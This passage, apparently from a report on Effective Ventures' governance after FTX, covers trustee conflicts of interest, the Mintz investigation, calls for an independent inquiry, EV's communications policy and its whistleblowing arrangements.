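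Eli Rose, one of EV UK's three trustees in that period, worked at Open Philanthropy and had significant influence over some of its grants to EV's projects, as did Claire Zabel, a trustee until March 2024. Another trustee, Patrick Gruban, used to co-direct Effective Altruism Germany, which received about £425,000 from EV UK that year. The accounts record that Gruban took no part in those grants. They contain no such statement about Rose and Open Philanthropy's grants, although the general disclosure rules also apply to him.

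Independence did not bring in an entirely new set of people either. When 80,000 Hours left EV in 2025, it named seven people to its two boards:

| Trustee or director | Board | Other role at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Weldon | Both | Chief operating officer of CEA, former EV board member |
| Alex Lawsen | Operating company | Open Philanthropy, formerly 80,000 Hours |
| Konstantin Sietzy | Operating company | UK AI Security Institute, a government body |
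| Joshua Rosenberg | Operating company | Head of the Forecasting Research Institute |
| Emma Abele | Operating company | Former head of METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Susan Shi | Charity | EV's general counsel, about to join CEA |
| Katie Hearsum | Charity | Chief operating officer of Longview |

The operating company has three directors from outside EV, its former projects and its main funder, while the charity has none. Robinson also connected the organisations, since he worked for both EV US and CEA and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. He agreed that separate chief executives would be better, because they would reduce the demands on his time and help avoid conflicts of interest, but argued that the two organisations' interests mostly coincided while CEA was still part of EV.

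The movement's leadership was small. In June 2023 MacAskill listed 17 people, including himself, whom he would count among its senior figures. All had held positions at Open Philanthropy or senior positions at EV. Two of them, Rose and Lincoln Quirk, were among EV UK's three trustees in 2025.

There is a reasonable case for having a funder's employee on a board. Grantmakers know the movement's organisations well, which helps because EV's trustees often had to consider how a decision would affect the rest of the movement. A grantmaker who sees the accounts as a trustee may also notice overspending before it becomes an emergency. A funder that provides more than half of a charity's income will influence it anyway, and a board seat at least puts one of the funder's employees under a legal duty to act only in the charity's interests.

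But Beckstead had the same legal duty in 2022, and the Commission still found it sometimes unclear whom he was acting for. Recusal also works poorly when one funder pays for most of the work, because almost every large decision affects that funder's money. On a board of three, the other two trustees may hesitate to outvote someone who can influence next year's grants. One for the World's representative recommended boards of six to eight, so that they could function with two people missing. Grantmakers on a board that size could offer advice and recuse themselves when necessary. EV UK still had three trustees in 2025, when it was about to close and had little to offer new ones.

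## Calls for a public investigation and for safe ways to speak up

Many effective altruists, who could not vote out EV's trustees, wanted an outside investigator to find out what the trustees and other leaders had known about Bankman-Fried and publish the answer. EV had commissioned an investigation soon after FTX collapsed, but it released only one finding. For months, its staff and trustees needed permission to speak publicly about FTX.

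### What Mintz found

EV hired the law firm Mintz partly because the FTX estate might sue and EV did not know what its people had done. It also wanted to show the Charity Commission that it was dealing with the problem and to learn whether anyone should lose an influential position. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that brought the case against Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents.

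In December 2023, Robinson announced in *EV updates* that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including project heads and trustees, knew about the fraud. A reader asked whether the firm would confirm this, and Halperin (2023) did so the next day. He added that the trial had since supported the finding, because three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

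This is good evidence that nobody at EV knew of the fraud, but most of EV's critics already accepted that. They wanted to know whether leaders had ignored earlier warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty, and whether EV had been careless in taking his money and promoting him. Mintz may have looked into these questions, but EV published nothing about them.

Robinson gave two reasons for withholding the rest. Some witnesses had spoken in confidence and had not agreed to publication. Publishing could also waive legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep its communications with its lawyers out of court. Privilege mattered a great deal while the FTX estate was a likely opponent and the Charity Commission's inquiry was open. By October 2024, when Robinson confirmed that EV would publish nothing more, EV had settled with the estate and the inquiry had closed. The concern about privilege was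 therefore weaker, though the promise to witnesses was as binding as before.

One commenter was harsher, arguing that if Mintz had cleared EV of negligence, EV would surely have announced that too. The argument has some merit, since EV had shown that it could release a single favourable finding without publishing the report. But it holds only if Mintz considered negligence.

### Kagan's resignation and the July 2024 demand

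Rebecca Kagan was a trustee of EV US during the crisis and resigned in 2023. She planned to explain why at the time but decided against it because writing about it was very hard on her and she doubted it would change anything. In April 2024 she published a short statement, *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*. She had left because of serious disagreements with EV's board and the movement's leaders over their conduct before and after FTX failed. In her account, some leaders ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and promoted him as a good person, then took no interest in reforms or investigations once the fraud was known.

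Kagan supported repaying the FTX estate and breaking up EV. She also wanted an external investigation with public results, and a clear statement of who, if anyone, leads effective altruism and what they are responsible for. She thought CEA was a logical place for both projects. She described the Mintz investigation as narrow and focused mainly on EV's legal exposure. As a former trustee, she was much better informed than most critics, but she did not say which leaders had ignored which warnings. Robinson, who had led CEA for about six weeks, replied that he had contacted her and would respond properly after a planned break.

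In July 2024 an anonymous forum user tried to supply the missing detail from public sources. The post, *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, showed that Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement's organisations were older than many readers realised. Before he founded Alameda, he had given at least £100,000 to 80,000 Hours, which had then raised only about £1 million in total. He had also been one of CEA's largest donors, worked there for about two months and sat on its American board until 2019. Leaders had rarely mentioned any of this since the collapse. The author saw nothing wrong with accepting the early gifts, but thought they could have later biased the recipients in Bankman-Fried's favour.

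The post then compared leaders' statements with press reports about two sets of warnings. The first concerned a dispute at Alameda in 2018, in which some of Bankman-Fried's colleagues tried to force him out. Time magazine, citing four people, reported that his co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. MacAskill said publicly that he had heard complaints about bad management and excessive risk-taking. He also said he had learned of the dispute only afterwards, while Time's sources said he was warned in the weeks before.

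The second warning came four months before the bankruptcy. The New Yorker reported that someone had told a private Slack group of the movement's leaders that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and that this could damage effective altruism. A member of the group told the magazine that the warning got surprisingly little response. MacAskill did not recall seeing it. Two years later, according to *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, no leader had publicly acknowledged the warning except to deny having seen it.

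The Slack warning is a good candidate for an investigation because the messages, if anyone has kept them, would show who replied and whether anybody took responsibility for following it up. The existing reports rely on anonymous sources and on memories of conversations from years earlier. None of this evidence shows that effective altruists should have caught a fraud that professional investors missed, and the post's author thought it very unlikely that they could have.

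The post also accused leaders of presenting departures as reform. Robinson had told the Washington Post that the organisation had reformed its governance by replacing leaders on the board and staff. Kagan, one of those replaced, had left because she thought there was too little reform. Habryka said he had repeatedly asked about the staff changes and knew of nobody whom CEA had dismissed over FTX. The accusation is fair about the departures, and Robinson later listed disagreement with EV's board among the reasons trustees had left. But EV did make a real reform by changing how it chose and vetted their successors.

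### Robinson's dilemma

In October 2024 Robinson explained why he was not convinced that EV or CEA should pay for a public investigation. Anything new would have to come from people with private information, many of whom had legal or reputational reasons to keep quiet. An investigator would probably have to promise them anonymity and report only in general terms. That would make the report less convincing to readers who distrusted the movement's leaders, because they would have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

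Robinson saw a similar problem in choosing the investigator. Sceptics would not trust someone from CEA or another established organisation, but he doubted an outsider could understand the movement well enough to satisfy its members. He thought the trial and the press had already revealed most of what mattered, and some people who asked him for an investigation had not realised how much was public. He also mentioned the cost. Legal fees for the Mintz investigation and related work came to more than $750,000, and EV's staff had spent a lot of time on it.

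That figure probably overstates what the critics' proposal would have cost, because it includes other legal work and EV had hired Mintz partly to prepare for a lawsuit. Several people in the July 2024 discussion preferred an investigator from within effective altruism who had no connection to FTX, and some suggested Rethink Priorities. A few months of one or two researchers' time would cost far less than a law firm.

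Robinson's prediction about witnesses is harder to judge. A former member of EV's board wrote in the same discussion that they had relevant information and would rather give it to an investigator, who could decide what was worth publishing, than post it themselves. But others expected most witnesses to stay away, because taking part would be unpleasant and could hurt their reputations. Some might cooperate to make sure their side was heard, but only if they thought other people were talking too.

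One commenter pointed out that private investigations usually need someone who can press witnesses to cooperate, such as an employer. In effective altruism, that would have meant the main organisations and their funder. Robinson, who predicted poor cooperation, was therefore running one of the few organisations that could have improved it. The July post suggested that CEA endorse an investigation without conducting it.

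### Three ways around the dilemma

The commenter who had criticised the Mintz announcement gave the most detailed answer to Robinson's dilemma. They proposed that EV publish a list of specific questions before an investigation began, and that the investigator commit to answering each one on a scale from "ruled out with very high confidence" to "almost certain". The questions might include whether anybody at EV had received concerns about Bankman-Fried, whether anybody had tried to silence a critic, and whether EV had been negligent by the normal standards for vetting donors. If EV refused to release an answer, readers could draw their own conclusions. Others also wanted the rules for redacting names and confidential details published in advance.

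This would deal with much of the problem. A reader could learn that leaders had very probably received a warning and done nothing, without learning who told the investigator. Investigators could add questions later, provided they could not quietly drop the original ones. But readers would still have to trust the investigator, because the scheme gives them no way to check the evidence behind an answer. It also protects witnesses less well when only a few people could have known something.

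*Proposals for an EA ombudsperson* described a permanent ombudsperson who would direct people to existing complaint procedures, handle cases where those procedures involved a conflict of interest, and publish second opinions on especially controversial decisions. No person or organisation would provide more than 20% of the funding, so the post would need at least five funders. That condition was hard to meet in a movement where, by one commenter's figures, a single Open Philanthropy programme provided 80% of CEA's budget in 2023.

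An ombudsperson who published views on possible crimes would also attract lawsuits. A commenter noted that a charity hosting the ombudsperson would have to either risk all its assets on that person's judgement or insist on approving what they published, which would end their independence. A separate legal entity would solve this but would need more money and administration. Even then, an ombudsperson would probably be more useful for handling future complaints than for working out what happened in 2018.

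Robinson himself described a third option, the "blameless postmortem" used in aviation. Investigators ask how a system allowed a mistake to cause harm and don't try to punish the person who made it. Witnesses have less to fear, and the report can be useful without naming them. For example, investigators might find that everyone in the Slack group assumed someone else would act on the warning, and recommend making one person responsible for handling such warnings.

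Some people doubted that even this was worth doing. One commenter argued that rumours are a bad way to detect fraud, and compared the movement to a bank that relied on its executives hearing gossip. The commenter said such a bank should introduce proper controls, and would not need to know exactly which executive had heard what. Another replied that it would be hard to design better controls, or to persuade anyone to adopt them, without a detailed case to learn from.

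Robinson's dilemma is most serious for an investigation meant to decide which leaders deserve blame, and a much weaker objection to a review of how people passed on warnings and why nobody acted. The Charity Commission had already done something similar on a smaller scale. Its report described EV UK's failings in general terms and did not name the trustees. But the Commission could legally demand documents, and a private reviewer could not.

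### The communications policy

EV's own rules had already made it hard to find out what happened. In November and December 2022, staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement related to FTX, including forum posts and podcast appearances. EV relaxed this rule slightly in late December. From February 2023, people needed approval only to discuss EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX. By October 2024, the rule covered little more than EV's legal structure and the details and legal implications of the settlement.

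EV's lawyers had repeatedly and strongly advised against public statements. A careless remark could help the FTX estate, whose lawyers had every reason to interpret it unfavourably. EV also did not know its own position well enough to be sure of avoiding mistakes. It needed time even to work out how much FTX money it held, because the money had come from several companies and some promised grants had never arrived.

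Having charities in two countries increased the legal risk of sharing information. English law protects fewer communications with lawyers than American law, but people are more likely to sue in the United States. Something that EV US shared with EV UK could therefore lose protection under English law and then be used against EV in an American court. This risk also limited what EV could tell its staff about why they had to keep quiet.

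EV's leaders suspected fairly early that the policy was too strict. When they pressed their outside lawyers for reasons, they often found that the advice was broader than necessary. Some people at EV came to believe that the original advice on privilege was wrong. But the few people who could rewrite the policy were busy with other parts of the crisis. Kagan and another trustee had meant to explain the policy in public, but both resigned soon afterwards. Robinson intended to finish their drafts but put other work first. Some staff were so confused or frightened that they stayed quiet even after EV loosened the rules.

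MacAskill tried many times to publish something about FTX while he was a trustee, but EV's lawyers strongly advised against letting him, partly because of the Mintz investigation. His reflections appeared in April 2024. The policy therefore explains much of the silence that critics took for evasion, but not all of it, since it applied only to people at EV. Karnofsky, who worked elsewhere, had acknowledged much sooner that he had heard worrying things about Bankman-Fried from former Alameda staff. The policy also doesn't explain why leaders still said so little about the Slack warning in mid-2024, when people at EV were much freer to speak.

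Robinson thought the policy had seriously damaged the community's understanding of what happened, hurt many people at EV and reduced trust in the movement's leaders. He regretted that EV had not learned sooner how legal privilege worked or publicly explained the policy. But he remained very unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake, because it may have prevented lawsuits and settlements that EV did not deserve, though this is hard to check.

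### Reporting problems inside EV

Critics also wanted people to be able to raise concerns before a crisis. The law gives such people limited protection. Britain protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to their employer or the relevant regulator, while American protection varies by state and by type of problem. These laws generally don't protect people who report an organisation they don't work for, and they do little for those who lose a grant or their reputation among future employers.

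These gaps matter more in effective altruism than in most fields. Many people live on small grants, the people who run the organisations know one another, and one funder supports much of the work. An employee who complains about one charity may reasonably worry about their prospects at all the others. Some people therefore suggested paying whistleblowers, as the American government does in some fraud cases. Critics feared that rewards would encourage false accusations, and one commenter proposed compensating people only for losses they suffered after reporting a problem in good faith.

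EV made its existing whistleblowing policy easier to find and use, but did not adopt payments. Staff could choose between several contacts, including a man and a woman, some less involved in effective altruism than others. They could also email the boards of EV UK and EV US directly or use an anonymous form, and UK staff could get independent advice. EV promised to try to protect a whistleblower's identity, but said an investigation or the law might require disclosure. This was more honest than an absolute promise, though it probably deterred some people from reporting.

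In February 2023, EV UK told the Charity Commission about a misconduct case involving a trustee, from before that person joined the board. The trustees investigated and found no wider pattern within the charity, but concluded that its complaints procedures could be clearer. In response, EV added more people to whom staff could report harassment, explained which cases it would escalate, and created a form for reporting anonymously to its executives. The Commission considered the revised policies broadly adequate and advised EV to strengthen them further.

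Robinson acknowledged that the result was still confusing. EV had separate policies on misconduct, harassment and grievances, and someone already hesitant to report a problem might not know which applied. EV also stopped giving regular reminders of these policies while its projects were leaving. The larger limitation was that nearly all the new reporting routes led to EV's own managers or trustees, so they would work well for a complaint about a project head but much less well for one about the whole board.

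### The search for an independent channel

Julia Wise, who worked on CEA's community health team, began a project in April 2023 to look for reforms across the movement's organisations. She announced it in *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations* and worked on it with Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. They did not set out to investigate FTX. A commenter on the June progress report, *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations*, questioned the project's impartiality because Wise belonged to the team that already handled many of the community's complaints.

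Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries and read nearly everything that forum users had written about reform in the previous year. The work took roughly two person-months. According to Wise's November 2023 summary, it identified few clearly good reforms, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a reform would help or do harm. The group published guidance on boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. It still wanted somebody to fully investigate the movement's connections with FTX, and knew of nobody who was doing so.

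Its list of unfinished projects went well beyond what EV had adopted. Wise, Gooen and Donald suggested a standing team to investigate donors and organisations, which Wise rated as more valuable than an FTX investigation. They also suggested that funders make clear that they disapprove of organisations that retaliate against whistleblowers, and that confidentiality agreements explicitly allow staff to report problems through an approved channel.

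They also wanted an alternative to CEA's community health team, especially for complaints about leaders of EV or Open Philanthropy, because no team can be expected to police its own bosses and main funders. A member of that team made this argument, which strengthened the case for an outside channel. But the team had already looked for people with good judgement who did not depend on either organisation, and had found very few. Several earlier attempts had failed because the people running them burned out or made decisions that others considered bad.

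In 2023 the closest thing to such a channel was a group of three community members who volunteered as contacts after the misconduct case. Open Philanthropy also accepted reports about the organisations it funded, which helped with complaints about a grantee but not about Open Philanthropy itself. For concerns about AI safety, the AI Whistleblower Initiative now offers confidential support from outside the organisations involved. It is unclear whether anything comparable covers effective altruist charities in general, or whether the three volunteers are still available.
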